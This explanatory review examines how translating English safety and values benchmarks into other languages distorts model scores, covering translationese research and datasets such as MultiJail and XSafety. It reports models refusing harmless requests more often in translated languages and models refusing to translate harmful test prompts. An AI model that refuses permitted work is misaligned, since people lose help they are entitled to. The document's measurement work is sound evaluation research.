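# How translation distorts multilingual safety and values benchmarks

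## Translated benchmarks and the scores they produce

People talk to AI models in dozens of languages, but most tests of whether those models behave safely are in English. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 publications on language model safety, which found that over 90% of them covered only English. The cheapest way to fill the gap is to translate an English test. The result is a *translated benchmark*, a fixed list of items written in one language and translated into others, which researchers give to a model to compare its behaviour across languages. A safety benchmark consists mostly of requests that a model should refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. A values benchmark consists of opinion questions or moral dilemmas meant to find out which views a model expresses.

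Comparing a model's English and Turkish scores is valid only if the Turkish items test the same thing as the English ones. When a model refuses fewer harmful requests in Turkish, its safety training may be weaker in that language, or translation may have changed the requests. A *translation artifact* is any property of an item that comes from its translation and can change a score.

### From an English item to a score

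*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, October 2026) is a good example of how translated benchmarks are produced. It used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to translate seven English sets into 11 languages, from French to Bengali. The sets include StrongREJECT (313 harmful requests) and XSTest (200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them). The researchers chose GPT-5-mini for its price. GPT-5.1 had made slightly fewer formatting errors on a pilot of 70 Thai items, but it would have cost about $145 for the whole job, against $97.

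A safety-trained model may refuse to translate safety prompts, a problem that ordinary text does not pose. In the pilot, GPT-4o returned what looked like refusals in place of some translations. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with commercial models in *TukaBench*, a benchmark for seven African languages, and used Google Translate for six of the languages and a small open model for Yorùbá. If benchmark makers drop the refused prompts without reporting it, the non-English versions probably lose their most plainly harmful prompts.

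Automatic format checks caught 978 failed translations in two of the seven sets, and repeated attempts reduced that number to four. A later audit of all seven found 274 items, 1.2% of those audited, that had passed the format checks but were still in English. Al Sahili and colleagues did not have bilingual readers check the meaning of the rest. For TukaBench, a quality estimation program, which scores a translation without needing a correct one for comparison, rated each machine translation between 0 and 1 and flagged anything under 0.50 as low. Two translators per language then corrected the text, a step known as *post-editing*. Without this kind of repair, many errors can remain. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) found errors in 71% of a sample of raw Bengali translations by a language model and in 36% of a Malay sample. After scoring and rewriting, the rates fell to 12% and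 3%.

The model under test receives the translated prompt, normally as a single message, and answers. Another language model, the *LLM judge*, grades the answer, since human graders for thousands of replies in a dozen languages cost too much. Some researchers machine-translate the answer into English before grading. Al Sahili and colleagues instead gave their judge the untranslated answer and the original English prompt. With this design, if the translation had turned a harmful request into a harmless one, the judge would grade a friendly reply against a request that the model never received.

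A translated benchmark produces one percentage score per language. In this collection, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, refused 97.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts in English and 69.5% in Turkish. Some unknown part of that 28-point gap may come from the Turkish prompts rather than from the model.

### Translated, localized and native-authored items

Suppose an English set contains the harmless question "Which flowers should I bring to my host at Thanksgiving dinner?" The *translated item* for France is the same question in French. Its grammar may be perfect, but the French don't celebrate Thanksgiving. A *localized item* changes only the holiday, replacing Thanksgiving with Christmas Eve (some researchers call this transcreation). For a *native-authored item*, a French writer starts from French life and might write something that translating the Thanksgiving question would not produce, such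 as a request for help with the card for a thank-you gift of chrysanthemums. Choi and colleagues point out that these flowers signify death in France, so a good answer would mention that.

Real benchmarks can mix these categories. The English prompts behind TukaBench contained few names of people or places, so the native speakers who adapted them to African settings had to add some. Akinode and colleagues warn that the adapted prompts are richer than the originals and not directly equivalent to them, so a change in score between the two versions cannot be attributed to the setting alone. The benchmark also includes 343 prompts about local exams, institutions and conflicts, which people based in Nigeria wrote in English. Translators then put these prompts into Yorùbá, Hausa, Amharic and the benchmark's other languages. Although their content is African, the translated prompts are not native-authored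 in the strict sense, because they were not originally written in the language of the test.

### What the scores count

Akinode and colleagues sort every answer to a harmful prompt into one of three bins. The *attack success rate* is the share of answers that substantively do what the harmful prompt asks. The *refusal rate* is the share that explicitly decline. The *deflection rate* is the share that do neither, usually because the model misunderstood the prompt and wrote about something else. By construction:

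attack success rate + refusal rate + deflection rate = 100%

Measuring *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, requires a different set of prompts. Without this measure, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Al Sahili and colleagues found that the small open model Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe XSTest prompts about as often in the 11 translated languages as in English, but its over-refusal rate rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7%.

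Definitions differ between benchmarks, so attack success rates from different papers are seldom comparable. Choi and colleagues count partial or indirect guidance as a successful attack, which is a broader definition than TukaBench's. They also report a "neutral-safe rate" for irrelevant or incoherent replies, which is close to deflection.

Values tests score which options a model picks, since no answer is wrong. In a questionnaire, the model picks a point on a fixed scale, such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers either average the picks into a position on an axis such as left to right, or compare their distribution with the answers people in a given country gave to the same survey. In a moral dilemma, the model chooses between two courses of action, and the score is how often it chose one of them, such as saving the larger group. A translation that turns "should"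 into "must" can change either kind of score, and researchers could not detect the mistranslation from the model's answers.

### MultiJail, XSafety and M-ALERT

Research on multilingual safety often uses three translated sets. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, made from 315 English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection of people's attempts to provoke an Anthropic model into harmful output. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) introduced M-ALERT, which was made from the English set ALERT and is by far the largest of the three.

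| Set | Makers | Size | Source language | Translation | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | Deng and colleagues | 315 items in each of 10 languages | English | Native speakers | Answer machine-translated into English, then GPT-4 |
| XSafety | Wang and colleagues | 2,800 items in each of 10 languages | Chinese for 13 of 14 categories, English for one | Google Translate, then two rounds of professional proofreading | Answer machine-translated into English, then ChatGPT |
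| M-ALERT | Friedrich and colleagues | About 15,000 items in each of 5 languages | English | Best of three machine translations | LlamaGuard-3, a multilingual safety classifier |

For M-ALERT, a quality estimation program picked the best of the three candidate translations. People checked only a subset, and nobody post-edited the rest. This approach is reasonable for French, German, Italian and Spanish, which machines translate well, but much riskier for Bengali.

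Wang and colleagues took 2,600 of XSafety's 2,800 items from a Chinese safety benchmark. They manually removed sentences tied to China and asked proofreaders to adjust any item that did not express the harm properly in the target culture, so the set is partly localized as well as translated. Later papers get the source language wrong. Choi and colleagues describe XSafety as a translation of English prompts. Ning and colleagues describe both XSafety and MultiJail as machine translations of English benchmarks, which is also wrong about MultiJail because human translators produced it.

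The 2023 version of ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English items and 8.1% of the Chinese ones. In 13 of the 14 categories, the English items were translated from Chinese, so bad translation into Chinese cannot explain the worse Chinese result there. Translation into English may still have made the prompts blunter and easier to refuse.

### The cue effect and the error effect

Translation can push a score up as well as down. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, a study of English knowledge and reading tests in Chinese translation, put the two pushes into one equation:

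translated score − natural score = cue effect + error effect

The *natural score* is what the same model would get on the same items if they read as though they had been written in the target language. The *cue effect* is the gain from traces of the source language, such as English word order, that help a model trained mostly on English recognise what an item is testing. The *error effect* is the change in score caused by distorted meaning. Of the four quantities, only the translated score is observable, so the equation does not measure anything by itself. It does separate the cue effect from the error effect, which people tend to lump together as "translation quality".

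Suppose a model would answer 140 of 200 questions correctly in natural Chinese, a score of 70%. On the translated test, leftover English phrasing helps it get 8 more questions right, but garbled translations make it miss 8 others. The cue effect is +4 points and the error effect is −4, so the translated score is also 70%. Anyone comparing the two totals would conclude that translation had done no harm, although 16 answers had changed. A second model, trained mostly on Chinese, has the same natural score. The English phrasing helps it with only 2 questions, and garbled translations make it miss the same 8. It scores 67% on the translated test and ranks below the first model, although the two do equally well in natural Chinese.

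A positive effect means the translated score is higher than the natural one. For a safety test, the convenient score is the share of harmful prompts that did *not* get a harmful answer, so a positive effect makes the model look safer than it is. In studies that report attack success, the same effect has the opposite sign. For a values test, the sign only gives the direction along the researcher's chosen axis.

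### How a bad translation can make a model look safer

A garbled question in a knowledge test nearly always lowers the score, so Lin and colleagues define the error effect as a loss. In a safety test, a garbled prompt need not lower the score, because a model that cannot understand a harmful prompt will often produce a useless answer that contains no harmful help.

A hypothetical model given 100 harmful prompts in natural wording complies with 20, refuses 75 and deflects 5. A translator then garbles 10 of the prompts, 4 from the complied group and 6 from the refused group, and the model gives all 10 useless answers, which count as deflections. It now complies with 16, refuses 69 and deflects 15. Its attack success rate has fallen from 20% to 16%, an error effect of +4 points on the safety score, even though it refuses 6 fewer prompts.

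The same arithmetic appears in published data when a model's grasp of a language is poor. Deng and colleagues ran MultiJail on Vicuna, an open model from 2023 without specific safety training. In English, 57% of its answers were unsafe, 38% safe and 5% invalid, meaning irrelevant or not a natural sentence. In Bengali, 23% were unsafe, 2% safe and 75% invalid. By the unsafe rate alone, Vicuna looks more than twice as safe in Bengali. Without the invalid answers, the unsafe share becomes 60% in English and 93% in Bengali, so Vicuna looks less safe in Bengali. That comparison isn't quite fair either, because only 80 Bengali answers remain and they may come from the easier prompts. Native speakers had translated these items, so the likely cause of the invalid answers is Vicuna's poor Bengali, but a bad translation would produce the same pattern in a competent model.

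Scoring answers only as harmful or non-harmful hides why an answer was harmless. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an automated audit of 200 answers that the main judge had labelled non-harmful, all from small models that had to work with Chinese or Hindi web pages. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model had declined because of the language or had failed to produce a usable answer.

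How much this matters today depends on the language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of newer commercial models and found that just 0.7% of responses were invalid or missing. They excluded those responses instead of counting them as safe. The problem can be larger in less widely supported languages. On the plain translated prompts in TukaBench, GPT-5.2 deflected none in Swahili but 13% in Yorùbá.

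Translation errors can raise as well as lower a model's unsafe rate in a safety test. A clumsy translation may hide the wording that triggers a refusal while leaving the request clear enough to answer. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine ones, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose slightly, from 10.19% to 11.15%.

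## How translated text differs from text written in the language

Translated text differs from text written in the language even when it contains no mistakes for a proofreader to fix. Translation scholars described this difference long before anyone translated a benchmark. In 1986 the Swedish linguist Martin Gellerstam compared novels written in Swedish with novels translated into Swedish from English. As Volansky reports in *On the Features of Translationese* (2012), Gellerstam saw the differences as a statistical pattern, not as a sign of poor translation, and called the pattern *translationese*. Scholars use the word neutrally for the traits that set translated text apart from native text.

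Gideon Toury later described two laws of translation. The law of interference is that features of the source text carry over into the translation. The law of growing standardization is that translators adjust the text to what is normal in the target language. A translation therefore falls between the source text and text originally written in the target language.

In 1993 Mona Baker proposed that some traits appear in every translation, whatever the source language. Scholars call these *translation universals*, and Baker's definition excluded traits caused by interference. Researchers look for them with a *comparable corpus*, which sets translations from several languages beside native texts of the same genre and period. They don't examine the source texts, which later made it hard to determine where a trait came from.

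### Four traits and how researchers measure them

*Simplification* means that the translation is plainer than the source text. If a close English version of a French sentence is "The minister, whom the scandal had all but finished, clung on," a translator who simplifies might write "The scandal had almost ruined the minister. The minister stayed in office." The usual measure is the *type-token ratio*, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The first version has 10 different words out of 11 (0.91), and the second has 9 out of 12 (0.75). The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it is only comparable between texts of similar length.

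*Explicitation* means spelling out what the source text leaves implicit. In Baker's example, the Arabic translation of the English sentence "The example of Truman was always present in my mind" added that Truman was an American president who had succeeded Franklin Roosevelt. Translators also spell out logical links, so researchers count connectives such as "therefore" and "moreover".

In *normalization*, which is close to Toury's growing standardization, the translator replaces unusual wording with conventional wording. For example, "Dunno, ain't my problem" becomes the equivalent of "I do not know, it is not my problem." *Lost in Translationese?* (2023) gives the example of a translation that drops an oddity of the source text. Possible measures of normalization include the ratio of contractions to full forms and the number of fixed word pairs, such as "stand trial".

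*Interference* is the influence of the source language on a translation. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a language model that translated the German phrase "mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen" word for word as "gain more quality of life". An English writer would more likely put "improve the quality of life". Researchers measure interference by counting function words, such as "the", "of" and "with", and sequences of parts of speech, such as the modal verb, base verb and participle in "must be taken". These counts reflect grammar more than topic.

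### Classifiers that recognise translations

To test whether such traits are real, researchers train a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into groups. They cut a corpus into chunks, turn each chunk into a list of numbers, such as the frequency of each function word, and train the classifier on most of the chunks. They then count how many of the remaining chunks it correctly labels as translated or original. With equal numbers of each, guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

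Baroni and Bernardini (2006), in *A new approach to the study of translationese*, trained classifiers to tell translated Italian articles on geopolitics from ones written in Italian. The classifiers got 86.7% right, well above the average of ten people who tried the same task, five of them professional translators. The cues included adverbs and personal pronouns. Italian writers can leave out a subject pronoun that English or French requires, but translators tend to keep it.

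In *Translationese and Its Dialects*, Koppel and Ordan (2011) trained a classifier to distinguish translated English from original English using only the frequencies of 300 function words, so that it could not rely on a text's topic. They compared European Parliament speeches translated from Finnish, French, German, Italian and Spanish with an equal amount of original English, in chunks of about 2,000 words. The classifier was right 96.7% of the time. "The" made up 15.3% of the words in the translations and 13.7% in the originals. "Therefore" was almost twice as common in the translations, and "moreover" was more than four times as common.

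Volansky tested which of the scholars' hypotheses held up, and later published the work with Ordan and Wintner as an article of the same title (2015). The corpus, again from the European Parliament, contained about 4 million words of original English and about as many translated into English from ten languages. Volansky trained a separate classifier on each of 32 features. The table shows a selection.

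| Trait | What the classifier counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | Type-token ratio (three versions) | 72–76% |
| Simplification | How common the words are in English (two versions) | 69–77% |
| Simplification | Mean sentence length | 65% |
| Explicitation | 40 connectives | 81% |
| Explicitation | How the text names people and places (three versions) | 54–58% |
| Normalization | Strongly associated word pairs | 66% |
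| Normalization | Contractions | 50% |
| Interference | Single parts of speech | 90% |
| Interference | Sequences of three parts of speech | 98% |
| Interference | Sequences of three letters | 100% |

Two of the middling results contradict the hypotheses they were meant to test. Simplification predicts shorter sentences in translations, but sentences in the original English texts were 2.5 words shorter on average. Only the translations from Swedish, Finnish and Dutch had shorter sentences than the originals. Normalization predicts more fixed expressions in translations, but the originals had more. The 50% result for contractions is little evidence either way, because parliamentary records contain hardly any.

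Interference is probably the stronger signal, although by less than the 100% accuracy suggests. The classifier using three-letter sequences had thousands of possible features, some of them from foreign surnames, while mean sentence length gives only one number per chunk. But when Volansky kept only the 300 most frequent sequences, accuracy was still 96%. Counts of single parts of speech also did nine points better than the 40 connectives, with about the same number of features.

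Most of this research concerns translation into English, whereas benchmarks are usually translated from English. There is less evidence for other target languages, but it is consistent with the English findings. Hu, Li and Kübler (2018), in *Detecting Syntactic Features of Translated Chinese*, gave a classifier the sentence structure of Chinese texts but not the words. It recognised human translations with an F-measure (a score that combines precision and recall) above 90%. The translations had more determiners, such as "this", and more subject pronouns, both of which Chinese writers often omit.

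### The mark of the source language

Koppel and Ordan also trained a classifier to identify the original language of a translated speech. It chose correctly among five languages for 92.7% of chunks, compared with 20% for random guessing. They concluded that translationese has dialects, meaning that English translated from Finnish differs from English translated from French.

They then trained classifiers on translations from one language and tested them on translations from another. Accuracy was 84.5% to 91.5% among French, Italian and Spanish, and 68.5% to 83.3% between German and any of those three. It was mostly around 60% between Finnish and the other languages, with one unexplained exception of 80.8% for a pairing with German. Classifiers can go wrong on words such as "me", which made up 0.15% of the words in original English, 0.03% in translations from Finnish and 0.20% in translations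 from German. A classifier trained on translations from Finnish would learn that "me" indicates an original text, and would mislabel speeches translated from German.

Related source languages leave similar marks on translations. In *Found in Translation*, Rabinovich, Ordan and Wintner (2017) used these marks to reconstruct the family tree of the source languages from translations alone. The marks remained even when a text had been translated twice in a row.

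Two safety benchmarks translated into the same language may differ because their source texts were in different languages. Most of XSafety was originally in Chinese, and all of MultiJail was in English. The same request would probably show different traces of translation in the two sets, even if the Chinese version had been translated into English first.

### Are the universals universal?

The best evidence for universals is that some traits recur in very different texts. Koppel and Ordan repeated their experiments on newspaper articles translated into English from Greek, Hebrew and Korean. "The" and most connectives were again more frequent in the translations than in original English, with "the" at 15.4% compared with 13.3%. When they pooled the newspaper articles with the parliamentary speeches, covering eight source languages, a classifier still distinguished translations from original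 English with 90.5% accuracy.

That last figure is only limited evidence that translations from different languages share a common set of interference marks, because the classifier had seen all eight source languages in training and could have learned a separate set for each. A harder test used only the 20 function words that best separated translations from originals across the five parliamentary languages. This raised accuracy from about 60% to above 80% for classifiers trained on translations from Finnish and tested on translations from another language, or the reverse. The words must therefore distinguish translations from Finnish in the same way as translations from the other languages, so there do seem to be some shared marks.

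Classifiers trained to detect translation in one set of texts do much worse on another. One trained on the parliamentary speeches classified only 64.8% of the newspaper chunks correctly, and one trained on the newspapers classified 58.8% of the speech chunks correctly. Some of that drop comes from the change of genre. Nearly all personal pronouns were rarer in the translated speeches than in the original ones, but in the newspapers the difference was significant only for "he" and "his". "Moreover" was a strong sign of translation in the speeches but was no more common in translated articles than in original ones. *A Parallel Corpus of Translationese* (2015) also notes that accuracy drops sharply in several studies when the genre, the source language or the medium (speech or writing) changes.

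Anthony Pym raised a more basic objection, which Volansky accepts. An earlier study had found that translators into English more often keep the optional "that" in sentences like "I know that he'd never get here in time", and interpreted this as explicitation. Pym argued that if the source languages require the equivalent of "that", as French does, the translators may simply have carried it over. Researchers can't tell from a comparable corpus, because it leaves out the source texts. The same doubt applies to Volansky's finding that original English has 2.25 times as many sentences beginning with "But" as translated English. Translators may be following the school rule against starting sentences with "But", or the difference may come from interference.

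Rabinovich and colleagues call interference the dominant characteristic of translated text. The classifier results mostly support them, though the connectives are the best candidate for a real universal. The traits depend on the pair of languages and the kind of text, so a benchmark maker can't apply figures from European parliamentary English to Thai or Yorùbá. Nearly all the measurements come from speeches, news and novels, which differ in genre from a request for help with a crime.

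### Human, machine and language-model translation

Early machine translation kept close to the structure of the source. According to the studies Kunz reviews in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), its sentence structure was less varied than that of human translation, and it used a narrower range of vocabulary and word forms than native text. Language models translate less literally than the older systems, but their output still differs detectably from native text.

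Kunz's own data are web pages that Google's language model Gemma-3-27B translated into English from 24 languages. A 100-megabyte sample of native English had a type-token ratio of 4.77%, while the translated samples ranged from 1.98% for Kinyarwanda to 3.58% for Javanese. The ratios are all low because each sample contains millions of words. The samples weren't translated from the same pages, and the Kinyarwanda web may cover fewer subjects, so translation probably accounts for only part of the gap. Kunz also trained small models on each sample and found that translations from structurally similar languages resembled each other, so machine translation also produces dialects of translationese.

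To measure literalness directly, Li and colleagues had several models translate 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English, then asked three expert translators to mark every unnatural passage. They counted a document as showing significant translationese if the marked passages made up more than 20% of its length. On average, 45.0% of the Chinese translations and 51.1% of the English ones passed this threshold. For Chinese, the share ranged from 36.0% for ALMA-13B, a specialised translation model, to 76.0% for Mistral-7B, a general model. Sentence structure copied from the source was a more frequent problem than literal phrases.

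The models were capable of more natural translations. When GPT-4 polished its own translations, the share of documents with significant translationese fell from 43% to 25% in one comparison. Asking for natural style in the original translation prompt didn't reliably help, and in another comparison the share rose from 50% to 53%. Li and colleagues blame the translation examples used to train the models. In a sample of this data, 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples exceeded the same 20% threshold. Much of the data comes from translation benchmarks such as FLORES, which use human reference translations. So professional translators may be about as literal as GPT-4 was, although this is a rough comparison between short examples and whole documents. The models in the study are also several generations old, and newer ones may be less literal.

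*Translationese-index* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats translationese as a matter of degree. The researchers told two language models to translate the same English paragraphs into Chinese, once literally and once idiomatically. Function words made up 50.2% of the literal versions and 46.5% of the idiomatic ones, while pronouns made up 5.9% and 5.2%. The type-token ratio was nearly the same (0.734 for literal, 0.739 for idiomatic). Annotators who saw both versions of a passage judged the literal one to be more like a translation in 92% of pairs. The wording of the translation prompt can therefore change how literal a benchmark is, and few benchmark papers discuss it. Automatic quality scores wouldn't reveal the change, since the paper's measure of translationese had little correlation with them.

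Post-editing may not remove these traits either. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) cites earlier work showing that corrected machine translation can be closer to machine output than to unaided human translation. An editor looking for errors will leave a stiff but correct sentence alone. If the earlier finding holds for African languages, TukaBench's corrected prompts still have machine traits.

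### What a one- or two-sentence prompt can carry

Many benchmark prompts are only one or two sentences long, and word frequencies reveal little in texts that short. On Koppel and Ordan's figures, a 2,000-word chunk from the parliamentary experiments contains about 306 uses of "the" if it is a translation and 275 if it is an original. A 20-word prompt would average 3.1 or 2.7, a difference too small to show whether a particular prompt was translated. "Therefore" would occur in about one translated prompt in 17 and one original in 33, and probably less often in practice, because a one-sentence prompt has no previous sentence for it to link to. The type-token ratio would be close to 1 in both cases, because such short texts repeat few words.

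Yemanberhan and colleagues come closest to testing text of this length, although they trained classifiers to separate machine from human translation, not translated from native text. The classifiers' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on the two kinds of text) was 51% to 71% on single English sentences and 66% to 86% on passages of up to 300 tokens, typically two to five sentences. The classifiers were worse at detecting translations by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than translations by the smaller models in their training data. That may be because the larger models translate better, or because the classifiers weren't trained on those models' output.

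However, interference can show in a single phrase. A literal Italian translation of the prompt "My brother says he will hit me if he finds out" is "Mio fratello dice che lui mi picchierà se lui lo scopre." It is grammatical, but an Italian would normally drop both instances of "lui" (he), and keeping them could suggest that someone other than the brother will do the hitting. A text this short can also contain copied word order, literal word choice, explicitation and normalization. For example, a translator might add a few words to explain what an American agency does (explicitation) or turn a slangy request into formal prose (normalization).

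The statistical traits become detectable again when the prompts are combined. With 315 prompts of about 20 words each, one language's version of MultiJail would have about 6,300 words, roughly the length of three parliamentary chunks. A classifier might recognise the whole set as translated but do little better than guessing on any single prompt.

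## English traces that survive translation

A copied phrase or word order matters to a benchmark only if it changes how a model answers. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) gives the example of "a silly thing happened". The literal Swedish translation is "en fånig sak hände", but a Swede would more likely write "något fånigt hände" ("something silly happened"). Swedish readers understand both, but a model that learned mostly from English text may process the literal version more reliably because it matches a familiar English sentence word for word.

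Training data is a second reason to expect an advantage. As Kunz and colleagues note, much of the web text in smaller languages is itself translated, and developers often translate the examples they use to train models to follow instructions. Such training data may contain more Swedish like "en fånig sak" than a Swedish reader would see. For both reasons, a translated item could be easier than a natural one, which is the cue effect in Lin and colleagues' equation. But the best-known early study of translation artifacts found that translation had lowered scores.

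### Separate translation in inference tests

In an inference test, a model must classify whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Models trained on English examples learn the shortcut of answering "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. XNLI, a standard multilingual inference test, began as an English set. Professional translators translated its premises and hypotheses separately into 14 other languages.

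Suppose the English premise is "The committee postponed the vote until Friday" and the hypothesis is "The committee postponed the vote." Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. One translator translates the premise into Spanish as "El comité aplazó la votación hasta el viernes", and another translates the hypothesis as "La comisión pospuso la votación." Both translations are correct, but the Spanish sentences share only "la votación". A model that relies on shared words will be less likely to answer "entailment", although that is still the right answer.

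In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2020), Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre found this pattern in XLM-R, a multilingual model they had trained on English inference examples. The correct answer is "entailment" for one third of the XNLI items. XLM-R gave that answer for 32.4% of the English items but only 27.0% of the translated ones, where it overused "neutral" instead. When the researchers adjusted the model to give each answer at the correct overall rate, its average accuracy across the 15 languages rose from 81.0% to 82.4%.

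They got a larger gain by machine-translating the English training examples into Finnish and back, again handling premise and hypothesis separately, so that the training data had the same artifact as the test data. Average accuracy rose to 83.2%, although the model had still trained only on English. The gap between English and the average of the other 14 languages shrank from 10.0 points to 6.8, with 0.9 points of the change coming from a lower English score. So about a third of the apparent weakness in other languages was probably due to the difference between original and translated text.

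Artetxe and colleagues had native speakers write 2,490 new examples in Spanish to check that the gain was specific to translated tests. The model trained on back-translated English scored 80.8% on these, almost the same as the 81.0% for the model trained on the original English. They then had professionals translate the Spanish set into English. The model trained on the original English scored 77.5% on this version, 3.5 points lower than on the Spanish, even though its inference training had all been in English. Translation errors may explain part of that drop.

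*Synergy with Translation Artifacts for Training and Inference in Multilingual Tasks* (Oh, Ko and Yun, 2022) reports a similar but smaller effect for models that classify product reviews and news stories. Models trained partly on back-translated text did 0.5 to 0.6 points better on machine-translated test items than models trained on the original text, and 1.1 to 1.6 points worse on original ones. The training text and the translated test items were in different languages, so the advantage came from a shared translation style, not shared words.

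Lin and colleagues cite the 2020 study as evidence that models exploit translation cues. But in XNLI, the cue was in the English originals, and translation weakened it. The size of the effect depends on how the translators worked. Artetxe and colleagues saw much smaller effects in question-answering tests whose translators had seen the question and the relevant passage together. A values benchmark with a scenario and a list of options could have the same problem as XNLI if its makers translate the two parts separately.

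### Machine-translation tests in the wrong direction

The clearest case of inflated scores comes from tests of machine translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual contest in which human judges rate systems from 0 to 100. To save money, the organisers used each test set in both directions. The 2017 Chinese–English set had 1,000 sentences that people had translated from Chinese news into English and 1,001 that people had translated from English news into Chinese. A Chinese-to-English system therefore spent half the test translating text back into English, its original language.

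Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, split the results of three contests by the original language of each sentence. Across 17 translation directions, the best system nearly always scored higher when its input was itself a translation. The largest gap was for English to Turkish in 2017, where the best system scored 40.0 on sentences originally written in English and 65.2 on sentences translated from Turkish. The effect was generally larger in the directions where systems were weakest.

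Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, averaged scores over all systems in two of the same contests. Systems scored higher when the input was itself a translation, by margins ranging from 1.65 points for Russian to English to 18.04 for English to Latvian. Differences in judges' strictness can't explain this, because each judge rated a random mix of sentences from translated and original input. The two halves of a test set contain different news stories, though, so easier stories may explain some of the difference.

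Graham and colleagues also re-examined a 2018 claim that a Chinese-to-English system had matched human translators. The human translations scored higher than the best version of the system on sentences originally written in Chinese (67.1 against 64.8), but lower on sentences that had been translated into Chinese from English (70.0 against 73.8). The apparent parity came from mixing the two sets, although each had only about 90 different sentences.

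Rankings also changed, mostly among systems that were statistically tied. In the 2018 Chinese-to-English contest, one system came ninth on both the full test and the sentences originally written in Chinese, but first on sentences translated into Chinese. The contest has since changed its test sets. *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes the 2019 sets as directional, meaning that the input is original text.

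The likely causes are simplification and interference, which leaves the input structured partly like the language the system has to translate it into. A chatbot that reads a Turkish prompt translated from English could benefit in the same way, to the extent that it processes Turkish through something like English. But it doesn't have to translate the prompt into English, so it has less to gain from English word order than a translation system does. The WMT figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect on a safety or values test.

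### Four estimates for Chinese

Lin and colleagues tried to measure the effect on modern chatbots. They used 228 Chinese items from MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects, and 100 from Belebele, a translated reading test. Since the natural score cannot be observed directly, they made four indirect estimates.

The first used *back-translation*, translating the Chinese items back into English. Three English-centric models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini) answered both the original English items and the back-translated ones. Accuracy was 2.2 points higher on the originals, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.4. Lin and colleagues call this their strongest single piece of evidence for a translation effect. The result depends on GPT-5.4-mini, which often failed to return a readable answer. Without that model, the difference is 1.5 points, with an interval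 from −0.8 to 3.9, which includes zero.

Even the full figure is weak evidence about Chinese, because the comparison gave the models only English text. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the back-translation could produce the gap. More fundamentally, an English cue that survived translation into Chinese could also survive translation back into English. It would then help the models equally on both versions and add nothing to the gap, so the comparison mostly measures what was lost in the round trip.

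For the second estimate, Lin and colleagues planned to have bilingual annotators rate the English traces in each Chinese item, to see whether items with more traces had larger gaps. They ran only a trial, in which one language model rated 26 items. Because 25 of these items had no gap, the trial could not show whether traces and gaps were related.

The third estimate compared MMMLU with 545 questions from INCLUDE, a collection of real regional exams, which Chinese speakers had written in Chinese.

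| Model | Translated (MMMLU) | Native (INCLUDE) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 78.2% | +0.2 (−6.4 to 6.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 64.5% | +2.9 (−4.3 to 10.1) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80.3% | 79.1% | +1.2 (−5.7 to 7.6) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 76.7% | 84.5% | −7.8 (−14.3 to −1.5) |
| Qwen-max | 72.7% | 85.1% | −12.5 (−19.0 to −5.9) |
| GLM-4.5 | 61.2% | 57.2% | +4.0 (−3.7 to 11.5) |

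Two of the three Chinese models did clearly worse on the translated test, while the English-centric models did about equally well on both. This could mean that English traces helped the English-centric models and stilted Chinese held back the others, but the two tests also ask different questions, and DeepSeek and Qwen may know more of what Chinese regional exams cover. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which evaluated 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages, found that translated tests were a better substitute for native ones when the two covered similar material.

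Only the fourth estimate held the items' content constant. DeepSeek-chat rewrote 119 of the MMMLU items in more natural Chinese, with instructions to keep the meaning, difficulty and order of options. A language model checked every rewrite, and two people checked a sample of 50. Average accuracy rose by 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1, whereas it should have fallen if English traces had been helping the models. The average excludes GLM-4.5, which gave a readable answer to only about a third of the rewritten items.

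Lin and colleagues then split the items into those with high and low "residue", their word for leftover English traces. Natural wording raised accuracy by 10.3 points on the high-residue items and lowered it by 1.5 points on the low-residue ones. Taken at face value, this means the leftover English was lowering scores, though the researchers had set out to measure how much it inflated them. The English traces may have made some questions harder to understand, or the rewriting may have fixed some translation errors as well as the style.

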